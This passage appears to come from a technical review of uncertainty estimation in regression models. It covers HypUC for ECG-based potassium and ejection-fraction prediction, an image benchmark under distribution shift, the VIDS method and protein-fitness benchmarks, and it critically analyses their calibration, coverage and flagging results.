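The first term is the absolute error, with more weight on rare values. The exponent λ₂ sets how much more. For ejection fraction it is 0.1, so a value 100 times rarer than another gets only 1.6 times its weight. For survival it is 0.5, so a value that much rarer would get 10 times the weight.

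The second term is twice the Gaussian NLL and has no weight for rarity. The paper lists settings of λ₁ = 1 and λ₃ = 0.0001, so the absolute error almost entirely determines the predicted mean and the features that the two outputs share. The variance layers can still learn because the Adam optimiser adjusts for the size of each parameter's gradients. This setup resembles the faithful regression described earlier, with the same risk that the shared features lose information about noise.

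After training, two corrections are fitted on validation data. The first, σ scaling, comes from medical imaging and multiplies every σ by one constant s. The best s² is the average of (y − μ)²/σ². With 2% rare values, this average mostly reflects the common ones. Suppose σ is right for common values and a third of the correct size for rare ones. Then s² is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 9 = 1.16, which raises σ by only 8%. Typical errors on rare values are still 2.8 times the corrected σ.

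The second correction, which Upadhyay and colleagues call hyperfine calibration, is meant to fix this. It divides the range of predicted values into many narrow bins. In each bin, it finds the smallest factor η for which more than a share ξ of the validation cases satisfy

|y − μ| < η s σ.

A new prediction gets the factor of the bin it falls in. The paper doesn't give the value of ξ. This matters because ησ is one standard deviation only if ξ is about 68%. If ξ were 95%, ησ would be nearly two standard deviations.

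These bins use only the predicted value, which a doctor would know before a blood test, but that limits what they can correct. If a patient's potassium is 6.8 and the network predicts 4.2, the patient gets the factor for 4.2, which is based almost entirely on people whose potassium really is normal.

HypUC flags ECGs using the entropy of the corrected Gaussian, ½ log(2πeσ²). Entropy rises with σ, so a threshold on entropy is equivalent to a threshold on σ. HypUC sets the threshold at a percentile of the validation entropies. At the 90th percentile, it flags about 10% of ECGs like those in the validation set, however accurate the network is. Scaling every σ by s shifts every entropy and the threshold equally, so only the bin factors, not the global correction, can change which ECGs are flagged.

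The rule also does not account for how close a prediction is to a clinical limit. It would flag a potassium prediction of 4.2 with a σ of 0.6 before one of 5.4 with a σ of 0.5. If both σ values are right, the first patient has a 1.5% chance of being above the limit of 5.5, and the second has a 42% chance.

### Error and calibration

The published results allow only a partial comparison of the steps. The table gives the mean absolute error of the complete system and of networks trained on unweighted absolute error, density-weighted absolute error, and the ordinary NLL.

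| Target | Absolute error | With density weights | Ordinary NLL | HypUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 7.78 | 6.30 | 8.13 | 5.38 |
| Age (years) | 7.93 | 7.64 | 8.22 | 6.70 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Ejection fraction (percentage points) | 11.78 | 10.71 | 12.24 | 10.21 |

Density weights reduced the error by 19% for survival and by 3% for potassium. These are averages over skewed test sets, so rare values have little effect on them. At least one baseline result is also wrong. For ejection fraction, a network trained on squared error has a reported mean absolute error of 13.56 and a reported mean squared error of 171.37, but the mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is 183.9.

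The calibration results cover only the ordinary NLL network and the complete system, so it is impossible to tell how much the global constant contributed and how much the bins did. The last column gives the NLL of a single variance for every ECG, set to HypUC's mean squared error, as a check like the one applied to VIR earlier.

| Target | UCE, ordinary NLL | UCE, HypUC | Test NLL, ordinary NLL | Test NLL, HypUC | Test NLL, single variance |
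|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2.37 | 0.58 | 5.89 | 3.45 | 3.42 |
| Age | 13.32 | 1.06 | 7.84 | 3.70 | 3.58 |
| Potassium | 1.83 | 0.41 | 8.76 | 3.12 | 0.61 |
| Ejection fraction | 10.56 | 1.68 | 9.83 | 4.28 | 3.87 |

HypUC's calibration error (UCE) is 76% to 92% lower than the baseline's, and its improvement in NLL is far too large to come from better mean predictions alone. But the baseline was very poor. If the published NLLs use the standard formula and the target's own units, a constant variance would have done as well as HypUC's predicted variances on survival and better on the other three targets.

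The interval results are harder to interpret. HypUC's "95%" intervals contain 91% to 94% of true values, compared with 88% or 89% for the baseline, and are 25% to 39% narrower. However, the paper defines them as the prediction plus or minus 0.82σ, while a Gaussian 95% interval uses 1.96σ. If σ were correct and the errors were normal, an interval of plus or minus 0.82σ would contain only 59% of true values. Either the formula is misprinted, or HypUC's σ is more than twice as large as it should be.

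For potassium, the average interval is 3.1 mmol/L long. Centred on a prediction of 4.2, it would run from 2.65 to 5.75, which includes low, normal and high potassium. Given HypUC's squared error, a fixed interval 1.75 mmol/L long would be enough for 95% coverage if the errors were normally distributed. The networks trained on standardised targets, so the published length may be in different units from the error, but the paper doesn't indicate this.

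HypUC's error falls consistently as a stricter threshold removes more flagged cases. Upadhyay and colleagues show this in curves for the test sets but give no figures. *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026), which cleans up noisy ECGs and predicts how badly each restoration may have gone, gives figures for a similar rule. Withholding the riskiest 20% of recordings reduced the average heart-rate error from 6.26 to 4.88 beats per minute (22%) in one test and from 10.48 to 9.34 (11%) in another.

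### What a missed flag and a needless flag cost

With the potassium figures above, about 200 of every 10,000 ECGs would come from patients with high potassium. HypUC's classifier, a set of decision trees that uses both the predicted potassium and σ, would miss 46 of them and raise about 1,370 false alarms. If the entropy rule flagged 1,000 of the ECGs for a blood test, and the flags were unrelated to these mistakes, they would catch about five of the 46 missed patients. If the variance is useful, the flags should catch many more, but the paper doesn't report how many.

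At least 954 of those 1,000 flags would go to people who aren't among the missed patients. In a hospital, each of these needless flags would lead to a blood draw and some waiting. *Evaluating regression and probabilistic methods for ECG-based electrolyte prediction* (von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues, 2024) points out that ambulance crews usually can't test blood. A needless flag there would leave the crew with a reading they can't use.

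A missed flag can do far more harm. If high potassium has caused a dangerous heart rhythm, the crew could treat it at once, for instance with an insulin-glucose infusion or intravenous calcium, but a confident prediction of normal potassium might lead them to look for another cause. A threshold that produces hundreds of extra blood tests to catch one such patient may be reasonable in a hospital, but to choose it, the hospital needs to know how many dangerous errors are caught at each flag rate, which a curve of average error doesn't show.

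### The patients with dangerous values

Upadhyay and colleagues report no flag rate, coverage or count of missed failures for high potassium or low ejection fraction. Sample size can't explain the omission, because 2% of the 1.7 million test ECGs, or roughly 34,000, had high potassium, enough to measure coverage to within a fraction of a percentage point.

They do plot the predicted spread against the actual spread of true values at each predicted value, and the two match closely. Grouping by prediction is a fair test, for the reasons Lerch and colleagues gave, and the match suggests that σ is reasonable when predicted potassium is high. But like the bin factors, this test doesn't show whether σ is reasonable for patients with a high true value and a normal prediction, who are most at risk from a missed flag.

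There may be many such patients. In von Bachmann and colleagues' data, from six emergency departments in Stockholm, potassium averages 3.99 mmol/L and the correlation between predicted and true values is 0.58. If the relationship is roughly linear and the predictions are right on average, patients with a true level of 6.5 have an average prediction of only about 4.8. The linear assumption may be too pessimistic, since severe hyperkalemia can change the ECG visibly. *Monitoring serum potassium concentration in patients with severe hyperkalemia* reports that another ECG model gave estimates below 5.5 for 22 of 348 patients with levels of at least 6.5. The study excluded these 22 from its analysis, although an uncertainty score would have been most useful for them.

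### Tests on other data

The Stockholm study is the closest independent check of the approach, though it didn't test HypUC itself. Von Bachmann and colleagues trained five mean-and-variance networks on ECGs taken within an hour of a blood test, and kept each patient's ECGs in only one part of the data. (The HypUC paper doesn't say whether ECGs from one patient could appear in both training and test sets, which would inflate its results.) Removing the ECGs with the highest uncertainty steadily lowered the error, and the learned variance worked better for this than disagreement among the networks. The learned variance also rose towards extreme potassium levels, where errors were larger. Its size matched the size of the errors less well, and the researchers describe the uncertainties as "not particularly well-calibrated".

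They then corrupted the test ECGs. With noise as strong as the signal, the mean absolute error rose from 0.304 to 0.368, and the learned uncertainty rose by about the same proportion, from 0.389 to 0.480. But when they blanked out random parts of each ECG, none of their uncertainty measures detected the missing parts, so a loose electrode might go unflagged. On patients first admitted in 2017 or later, after the training period, the error was slightly lower than on the random test set, but this result measures the accuracy of the predicted mean, not of the variance.

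Results for other clinical values are similar. *The segmentation ceiling* (2026) predicts ejection fraction from heart videos with β-NLL. Its σ tends to be larger for low, rare values (a correlation of −0.39 with ejection fraction) but correlates at only 0.29 with the size of the error. QUMPHY, a project on uncertainty in medical signals, compared eight uncertainty methods on detecting an irregular heartbeat and estimating blood pressure, and found that the best method depended on the measure of reliability.

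Upadhyay and colleagues announced in 2023 that a hyperkalemia algorithm based on HypUC would undergo a prospective clinical study, which would test it on new patients as they arrive. No report of that study appears to have been published. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* (Kaur, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from a search up to June 2026. Ten estimated potassium as a continuous value, three included prospective validation, and few reported calibration. In the only randomised trial, alerts for abnormal potassium did not significantly increase treatment within three hours overall, though patients flagged for high potassium did benefit.

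Newer prospective studies also focus on detection. Mayo Clinic's *A Study to Detect Hyperkalemia Using Smartphone-enabled Electrocardiogram (EKG) (REACT)* has finished testing an earlier algorithm with a portable six-lead device, and in 2025 AccurKardia, an ECG software company, announced a pilot of its own detector with more than 150 patients. A detector can do well in such a trial without outputting a variance, so a trial of flagging would also need to record which estimates the system flagged and how wrong the unflagged ones were.

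## Image regression when the test labels or the source of the data change

The electrocardiogram studies tested predicted variance mostly on patients like those in the training data. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) introduces a benchmark whose test images differ from the training images in a known way. The benchmark mainly measures interval coverage, which shows whether the scale of the uncertainty stays accurate after a shift. It also tests flagging by letting a network decline to make predictions for the images with the highest predicted variance.

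### Twelve variants and one procedure

The benchmark has twelve variants. Six are synthetic, with three versions of each of two tasks: counting the cells in an artificial microscope image and estimating the angle of a rendered chair. The other six use real images, four of them medical. All images are 64 by 64 pixels, and the training sets contain between 6,592 and 20,614 of them. The procedure is the same for each variant:

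1. Train a ResNet34, a widely used image network, on the training set. It turns each image into 512 numbers, called features, and small output layers turn the features into a prediction and an uncertainty.
2. Compute 90% intervals for a validation set. Except in the two synthetic baselines and one medical dataset, which have no deliberate shift, these images resemble the training images more closely than the test images do.
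3. Find the amount that must be added to both ends of every interval so that exactly 90% contain the true value. The amount is negative if the intervals are too wide.
4. Add the same amount to the intervals for the test images and measure their coverage.

The third step starts every method at 90%, so a large shortfall on the test images must come from the shift. Gustafsson and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind per dataset and averaged the results over five randomly chosen networks or five random ensembles.

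The study compared five kinds of interval. "Conformal prediction" gives every image an interval of the same width. "Ensemble" uses five ordinary networks and sets the width by their disagreement alone. "Gaussian" is a single network that predicts a mean and a variance and is trained on the NLL, and "Gaussian ensemble" combines five of these. The fifth is quantile regression.

### Labels missing from training

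In Cells-Tails, the training and validation images show between 51 and 150 cells, and the test images show between 1 and 200. Cells-Gap removes the middle of the range from training instead of the two ends. The chair datasets have the same two variants, with angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals on the test images. The last column is an estimate for only the labels missing from training.

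| Variant | Labels in training | Conformal prediction | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression | Gaussian, missing labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1 to 200 | 91.2% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 90.5% | none missing |
| Cells-Tails | 51 to 150 | 55.4% | 50.1% | 54.4% | 58.7% | 52.2% | 19% |
| Cells-Gap | below 50, above 150 | 64.0% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 64.5% | 42% |
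| ChairAngle | 0° to 90° | 90.5% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 90.6% | none missing |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 15° to 75° | 61.6% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 7% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | below 30°, above 60° | 66.0% | 75.0% | 69.4% | 73.1% | 69.6% | 28% |

The estimate assumes that all test labels are equally common and that coverage stays at 90% for labels in the training range. In Cells-Tails, half of the test images then have familiar counts. If c is the coverage on the other half,

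0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × c = 54.4%,

so c is 18.8%. More than four in five of the single network's intervals miss when the count is outside the training range. The Gaussian ensemble's 58.7% implies about 27%, which is better but still far from 90%.

A prediction just outside its interval lowers coverage as much as one far outside it. The single network's intervals in ChairAngle-Tails are about 1.1 degrees wide on the validation images, so an error of 0.6 degrees can be a miss. The 7% coverage therefore shows that the intervals are wrong, but the predictions may still be good enough for some uses. In Cells-Tails the intervals are about 15 cells wide. Results for Cells-Gap also vary a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for the single Gaussian network.

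Gustafsson and colleagues also increased the shift in steps, keeping the training counts at 51 to 150 and widening the range of test counts. The share of test counts missing from training rose from 21% to 34%, 43% and then 50%. Coverage fell at every step, as it did when they widened the gap in the chair angles. Much of this fall would happen even if the coverage for each count stayed the same, because every step adds more images with counts outside the training range. With 90% coverage inside that range and 19% outside it, overall coverage would be 75%, 66%, 59% and 54%.

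### A guarantee whose condition fails

The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to these test images, because they have 1 to 200 cells while the validation images have 51 to 150, so the two sets aren't exchangeable. This affects all five methods in the benchmark, since the third step of each is a conformal correction. In the plain conformal method, 90% of the validation errors were below about 7 cells, but this is not evidence about the error on an image with 190 cells.

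Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees can give users a false sense of security if nobody checks whether the condition is realistic. Coverage on the validation set was 90% by construction, so it could not have revealed the problem. Raising the nominal coverage level does not solve it. In Cells-Tails, nominal 95% intervals from the single Gaussian network covered 59% of the true counts.

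### Declining the uncertain images

A network with poor intervals could still be useful if it declined the images on which it fails. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this with the single Gaussian network and three scores:

- Predicted variance, σ²(x).
- Nearest-neighbour distance, the average distance between an image's features and the ten most similar sets of training features. The distance depends on the angle between two feature vectors and ignores their length.
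- Feature density. A Gaussian mixture model, a sum of four bell-shaped distributions, describes where the training features lie. An image scores as uncertain if its features have a low density under this model.

For each score, the threshold is set so that 95% of validation images score below it. On data similar to the validation set, the network should therefore make no prediction for about 5% of images. The table gives the coverage of the prediction intervals for the remaining images, with the prediction rate in brackets.

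| Variant | No declining | Predicted variance | Nearest neighbours | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54.4% | 68.7% (0.69) | 85.9% (0.57) | 89.0% (0.54) |
| Cells-Gap | 66.0% | 65.3% (0.97) | 87.4% (0.54) | 89.1% (0.49) |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62.3% | 64.8% (0.92) | 86.0% (0.70) | 90.2% (0.66) |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69.4% | 69.0% (0.98) | 91.2% (0.67) | 91.2% (0.65) |

Declining images by feature density restored coverage to about 90% in all four variants, and the share declined roughly matched the share of images whose labels were missing from training. Declining them by predicted variance made almost no difference in three of the variants. It helped in Cells-Tails, where the 31% of images declined included about half of all the misses, but almost a third of the remaining intervals still missed the true label.

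However, coverage can stay the same even when σ ranks the images usefully. If σ were right for every image, 90% of the intervals would contain the true value whether σ was large or small. Declining the images with a large σ would then lower the average error but leave coverage at 90%. The benchmark doesn't report the error on the accepted images.

The prediction rates for the two Gap variants show that the predicted variance hardly ever crossed the threshold for labels in the gap, although most of the intervals there missed the true label. In Cells-Gap, about half of the test images have familiar counts. The network should decline 5% of those, or 2.5% of the whole test set, even if it never declines an image with an unfamiliar count. It declined 2.5% in total. In ChairAngle-Gap, where two thirds of the angles are familiar, the expected rate is 3.3%, and the network declined 1.9%.

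### Why the variance stays low

The variance output has no residuals to learn from at the missing labels, as with the missing ages in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. In Cells-Gap, the network learns a suitable σ for images with fewer than 50 cells and another for images with more than 150. An image with 100 cells probably has features between those of the two groups. If the output layers change smoothly with the features, they will give this image a σ between the two learned values, even though its error is larger than both values.

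Outside the training range, σ can be large or small. Crowded images are presumably harder to count, so σ may rise with the number of cells. If that trend continued there, images with 190 cells would get a large σ and images with 10 cells a small one. The network would then flag roughly half of the missing counts in Cells-Tails. The actual figure is about 57%, assuming the network also flagged 5% of the images with familiar counts. Gustafsson and colleagues don't break the variances down by count, so this explanation is a guess.

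The density score avoids the problem because it needs no residuals. It depends only on where an image's features lie, and few training features lie between the two groups in Cells-Gap. However, the score works only if the network gives unfamiliar images unusual features. If a toddler's features resemble a thirty-year-old's, as they did in the network that Yang and colleagues examined, a density model could score the toddler's photograph as typical.

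Disagreement among networks falls between the two. When the Gaussian ensemble declined to predict on the images where its five means differed most, coverage rose from 62% to 75% in ChairAngle-Tails and from 73% to 79% in ChairAngle-Gap, with a prediction rate of 0.77 in both cases. In Cells-Gap, coverage fell from 71% to 68% because the declined images had wide intervals that almost always contained the true count. The five networks must have agreed fairly closely on many of the counts they got wrong.

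### New hospitals, countries and cities

For the real images, Gustafsson and colleagues changed the source of the data or, in one case, the stage of the heartbeat:

- AssetWealth predicts a region's wealth index from satellite images, and tests on African countries that were not in the training set.
- VentricularVolume estimates the volume of the heart's left ventricle from an ultrasound image. The training images show the heart at the end of a contraction, when the volume is small, and the test images show it just before one, when the volume is large.
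- BrainTumourPixels estimates the size of a tumour in a slice of an MRI scan, with a random split of scans.
- SkinLesionPixels estimates the size of a skin lesion. It trains on images from Austria and tests on images from Australia.
- HistologyNucleiPixels estimates the area of cell nuclei in stained tissue. The test images come from a different institution, which prepares and stains its tissue differently.
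- AerialBuildingPixels estimates the area of buildings in aerial images. It trains on Austin and Chicago and tests on West Tyrol, a rural part of Austria.

| Dataset | Conformal prediction | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssetWealth | 87.1% | 87.3% | 84.5% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| VentricularVolume | 60.3% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 71.1% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
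| SkinLesionPixels | 70.8% | 74.2% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 72.0% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 84.1% | 81.3% | 58.9% | 54.9% | 68.4% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 63.8% | 77.2% | 69.9% | 81.2% | 76.3% |

No method reached 90% on any of the six. The shortfall on brain tumours is small and may not be due to a shift. The 6,252 test slices come from only about 100 scans, and slices from the same scan resemble each other, so chance differences between patients affect the result more than they would with 6,252 independent slices.

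The single Gaussian network, whose interval width depends on the image, covered more true values than conformal prediction with its constant width. Coverage was 73% against 60% on heart volumes and 80% against 71% on skin lesions, though the network's intervals were also 9% wider on the heart validation images. The predicted variance probably rose on these unfamiliar images, since the threshold that declines 5% of validation images declined 31% of the heart images and 22% of the skin images.

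On the tissue images, large variances should have become more common at the new institution, but they became much rarer, and the same threshold declined only 0.1% of the test images. The constant-width intervals still covered 84%, which suggests that the errors there had not grown much. The Gaussian network's intervals were wider than these on the validation set, but they covered only 59% on the test set. Gustafsson and colleagues write that it is unclear why the methods with variable widths perform poorly on this dataset. It would make sense if σ fell and the errors did not, though that doesn't explain why σ fell. The colour of the stain might have affected it.

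A user cannot tell from the validation results which of these cases applies. An ensemble of Gaussian networks was the best of the five methods on heart volumes, skin lesions and aerial images, and the worst on stained tissue.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

The density score worked almost perfectly on the synthetic images but mostly failed on the real ones. The coverage and prediction rates let us estimate how many missed intervals each score declined. A score that declined images at random would decline the same share of the missed intervals as of all images. The estimates below are for the single Gaussian network, with Cells-Tails for comparison.

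| Dataset | Images declined, variance | Misses declined, variance | Images declined, density | Misses declined, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 31% | 53% | 46% | 87% |
| AssetWealth | 7% | 9% | 6% | 10% |
| VentricularVolume | 31% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 2% | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 22% | 23% | 15% | 25% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 11% |
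| AerialBuildingPixels | 29% | 36% | 35% | 49% |

On heart volumes, the density score declined 29% of the images, but coverage rose only from 73.1% to 75.2%. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation across the five networks, which was about 6 points before any images were declined. The shift did affect the score, which declined almost six times as many images as it would have on familiar data. But about 32% of the declined intervals missed the true value, compared with 25% of the accepted ones. In Cells-Tails, those figures were 86% and 11%.

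The results were slightly better on skin lesions, where coverage rose from 79.7% to 82.2%, and on aerial images, where it rose from 69.9% to 76.5%. On stained tissue, coverage rose only from 58.9% to 59.6%. Nearest-neighbour distance did no better overall, and it lowered coverage on the aerial images to 65.2%.

Gustafsson and colleagues say it is not clear why synthetic and real images differ so much. They suggest that real images may need a better model of which inputs are normal than a simple density over features.

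Another possibility is that unfamiliarity and error coincide in the synthetic variants because of how the variants were built. The only unfamiliar thing about an image in Cells-Tails is its count, which is what the network has to predict. A real image can be unfamiliar in ways that don't affect the answer, such as the brand of scanner. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) makes this argument about distance-based scores in general, using the example of a classifier with one input. If its training data lie near the boundary between two classes, it will still do well on unfamiliar inputs far from the boundary. If its training data lie only at the extremes, it will do badly on unfamiliar inputs near the boundary.

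If this is right, a better density model would not close the gap by itself. The six real datasets offer some support, since five of them rank in the same order by the density score's prediction rate and by the Gaussian network's coverage, from brain tumours at the top to aerial images at the bottom. The exception is stained tissue, where the score accepted 91% of images but coverage was lowest. The density score may therefore be better at warning that a whole batch of images has changed than at identifying which predictions in the batch are wrong, though six datasets are too few to establish this.

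Coverage also depended on the settings. On the aerial images, giving the mixture model eight components instead of four raised the coverage of accepted images from 77% to 85%, and replacing the angle-based nearest-neighbour distance with Euclidean distance raised it from 65% to 82%. Neither change helped consistently on the other real datasets, and someone without labels from the new source couldn't have known which setting to choose.

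### Newer tests

No one appears to have published a rerun of the full benchmark with a newer or pretrained network. Gustafsson and colleagues used ResNet34 for its simplicity and left stronger networks to future work. A pretrained network might represent unfamiliar images better, but the density score may be hard to apply to its features. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the large pretrained image model DINOv2. It describes direct density estimation on DINOv2's features as unreliable because they have so many dimensions, and measures their angle to average training features instead.

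*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) introduces GAPA, which adds uncertainty estimates to a trained network, and compares it with ensembles and a feature-density score on classification tasks. On strongly rotated images, GAPA had a better NLL than most of the alternatives. But in classification, the worst outcome for an unfamiliar image is a confident wrong label, and a good NLL there doesn't show that a regression interval would have the right width.

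The closest recent test uses tables of engineering measurements instead of images. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven datasets at three levels of shift. At the hardest level, the models had to predict such things as the strength of concrete older than any specimen in the training data, or the remaining life of jet engines with a new kind of fault. The target was 95% coverage. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under the hardest shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. (The twelfth, a weighted conformal method, declined 85% of cases on average.)

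Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked under the hardest shift, so the failures in the image benchmark are unlikely to be specific to ResNet34 or small images. They also found that the methods fail in different ways. Intervals from tree-based models stop changing once an input leaves the training range. Gaussian processes, models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, sometimes reached full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the target's whole range.

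Lawal and colleagues found that ensembles on engineering data ranked their errors correctly but made their intervals too narrow. Low coverage under a shift therefore doesn't rule out a useful ranking, at least for ensembles on this kind of data. The image benchmark couldn't show this because it measured coverage, which doesn't separate the ranking of errors from the width of the intervals. Lawal and colleagues also found that coverage fell most where the prediction error grew most, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Gustafsson and colleagues saw a similar pattern on images, again except on stained tissue.

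Tuning on familiar data didn't help with the hardest shift. A setting's improvement on validation data predicted its improvement under milder shifts, but had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with its improvement under the hardest one.

With some labelled examples from the new source, the conformal guarantee applies again, and the difficulty is the width of the intervals. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) studies this case, in which the training data differ from the test data but the held-out examples come from the same source as the test cases. Suppose a network trained on contracted hearts underestimates the volume of full hearts by 20 ml on average, with a standard deviation of 5 ml. An interval centred on the prediction has to extend about 26 ml to each side to reach 90% coverage. If the method first corrects for the average error,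 about 8 ml is enough.

Subtracting the average error is less reliable when there are few held-out examples, because the average is then uncertain. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues therefore propose a score that leaves the network's predictions unchanged when the held-out errors centre on zero and corrects for the average error when they clearly don't. They tested it on synthetic, tabular and image data, and it made intervals much narrower under a shift. This is little evidence about whether σ identifies the worst predictions, because that depends on how interval width varies between images.

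### VIDS, a method designed for shift

Slavutsky and Blei's own method, Variational Inference under Distribution Shift (VIDS), is Bayesian. A Bayesian model keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and the spread of their predictions is the uncertainty. VIDS lets this range depend on the new input as well as on the training data.

To see why, suppose a model predicts a + bx, and x was always 0.5 in training. The weights a = 3, b = 0 and a = 2, b = 2 both predict 3 for every training example, so they fit the data equally well. At x = 5, the first pair predicts 3 and the second predicts 12. An ordinary Bayesian model keeps both pairs, so it would already show more uncertainty at x = 5. VIDS also revises how plausible the different weights are when it receives an unusual x.

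In practice it works as follows:

1. Train a network on the training set and keep its feature layers.
2. Draw many small random samples from the training set and treat each as a possible test set. By chance, some of them will differ noticeably from the full set.
3. Train a second network that receives the average training features and the features of a new input, and outputs a mean and a variance for each weight in the final layer. The training penalises large differences in performance between the samples.
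4. For a new input, draw several sets of final-layer weights and measure how much their predictions vary.

Slavutsky and Blei tested VIDS on a straight-line relationship with noise that grows with x. Training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs from 0 to 1. VIDS had an RMSE of 0.068, compared with 0.081 for the best of three distance-based methods. If the noise has a standard deviation of x/10, no method could get an RMSE below about 0.058. In their plots, VIDS was the only method whose uncertainty grew with x as it should.

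The evidence on real regression data is weaker. The VIDS paper split each of three standard datasets, on house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, into two clusters, then trained mostly on one cluster and tested mostly on the other. VIDS had the lowest average RMSE on all three datasets. But the paper reports no coverage, NLL or other measure of uncertainty for them, so the results show more accurate predictions under a shift but don't test the predicted variance.

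Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough random samples of the training data, at least one will probably resemble the unknown test distribution, provided the test inputs fall in regions where there are training inputs. If the inputs fall into ten regions and the resemblance has to be within 0.1, their bound requires more than 10²² samples, while the regression experiments used 10 or 30. The bound is a worst case, and VIDS may work well with far fewer. But no number of samples from images with 51 to 150 cells will contain an image with 190. Slavutsky and Blei extend the proof to test distributions that lie slightly outside the training data, whereas half of the test images in Cells-Tails lie outside it.

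## Predicting the fitness of protein variants far from the training set

Protein engineers need predictions outside the training data because they are looking for proteins better than any they have measured. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Engineers swap some of the amino acids in a protein to improve a measured property called fitness, such as how tightly the protein binds to its target. A chain of N amino acids has 20ᴺ possible sequences, and *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* describes functional ones as vanishingly rare. The standard laboratory method, directed evolution, changes a working protein a little at a time and keeps the improvements. It can get stuck at a sequence that no single change improves, even if a combination of changes would.

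A regression model can score such combinations before anyone makes them. But the most promising ones differ from most of the training data in both fitness and sequence, so a reliable σ would be especially useful for them.

### Three datasets and eight splits

Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, compared seven uncertainty methods on three datasets from a public benchmark, Fitness Landscape Inference for Proteins (FLIP):

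- GB1 has 8,733 variants of part of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies.
- AAV has 284,009 variants of a virus's shell protein, the kind of data behind AAV2-DIR. Of these, 82,583 are mutated sequences and 201,426 are designed ones.
- Meltome has 27,951 data points on how well proteins from 13 species withstand heat.

| Split | Training sequences | Test sequences | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB1, AAV and Meltome, Random (three splits) | random selection | random selection | none |
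| GB1, 3 vs. Rest | up to 3 mutations | 4 mutations | moderate |
| GB1, 2 vs. Rest | up to 2 mutations | 3 or 4 mutations | moderate |
| AAV, 7 vs. Rest | up to 7 mutations | more than 7 mutations | moderate |
| GB1, 1 vs. Rest | up to 1 mutation | 2 to 4 mutations | high |
| AAV, Sampled vs. Designed | mutated | designed | high |

For the 2 vs. Rest split of GB1, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), which studies how protein models represent interactions between mutations, reports 424 training variants and 8,309 test variants. The 1 vs. Rest split can have at most 77 training sequences, the original protein and 4 × 19 single mutants, because all the mutations are at four positions. Mutations also interact, so two changes that each weaken binding may be harmless together. Single mutants include no examples of such interactions, so a variance output trained on that split has no residuals from interactions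 to learn from.

### What each method counts as uncertainty

Two of the seven methods are Bayesian ridge regression, which is a linear model, and Gaussian processes. The other five use the same convolutional network, a type that looks for short patterns along the sequence:

- The variance output comes from a network trained on the NLL.
- The evidential network reports the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic variances.
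- The ensemble measures disagreement among five networks without variance outputs.
- Dropout measures disagreement among ten predictions from one network, each with random parts switched off.
- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) also uses ten predictions, each with different random weights in the last layer.

The last three methods estimate uncertainty only from disagreement among predictions, without adding a learned variance, so their intervals should be too narrow unless that disagreement is large. Dropout had an advantage in the comparison because Greenman and colleagues tried five dropout rates and reported the one with the best calibration.

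They also tested two ways of representing a sequence. One-hot encoding marks which amino acid is at each position. The other uses ESM-1b, a 650-million-parameter language model pretrained on protein sequences, to turn each position into 1,280 numbers, which they averaged over all positions.

### Results as the shift grows

The benchmark measures calibration by the miscalibration area, which is the area between the curve of actual against stated interval coverage and the line of perfect agreement. Zero is best. The area alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident. If errors are normal, it is 0.205 whether every σ is half or twice the correct size. Greenman and colleagues therefore also report the coverage of ±2σ intervals, which should be about 95%, and their average width as a share of the range of training labels.

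| Measure | Without shift | As the shift increases |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | tends to be lowest | increases substantially on AAV and GB1 |
| Miscalibration area | poor for some methods | usually increases slightly on AAV and GB1, but some methods are well calibrated on the hardest splits |
| Interval width | varies by method | typically increases on GB1, stays similar for most models on AAV |
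| Rank correlation, prediction and true value | highest | generally falls, but is higher for AAV's designed sequences than for 7 vs. Rest |
| Rank correlation, σ and error | variance output and evidential network usually best | those two still usually best under moderate shift, near zero for most methods on the hardest splits |

The last row matters most for flagging. The variance output was among the best methods at ranking errors under low and moderate shift but did poorly under high shift. Greenman and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the fact that it measures noise in the data. For some methods, uncertainty and error were negatively correlated, so the more confident predictions tended to be worse. The image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues does not directly test how well uncertainty ranks errors.

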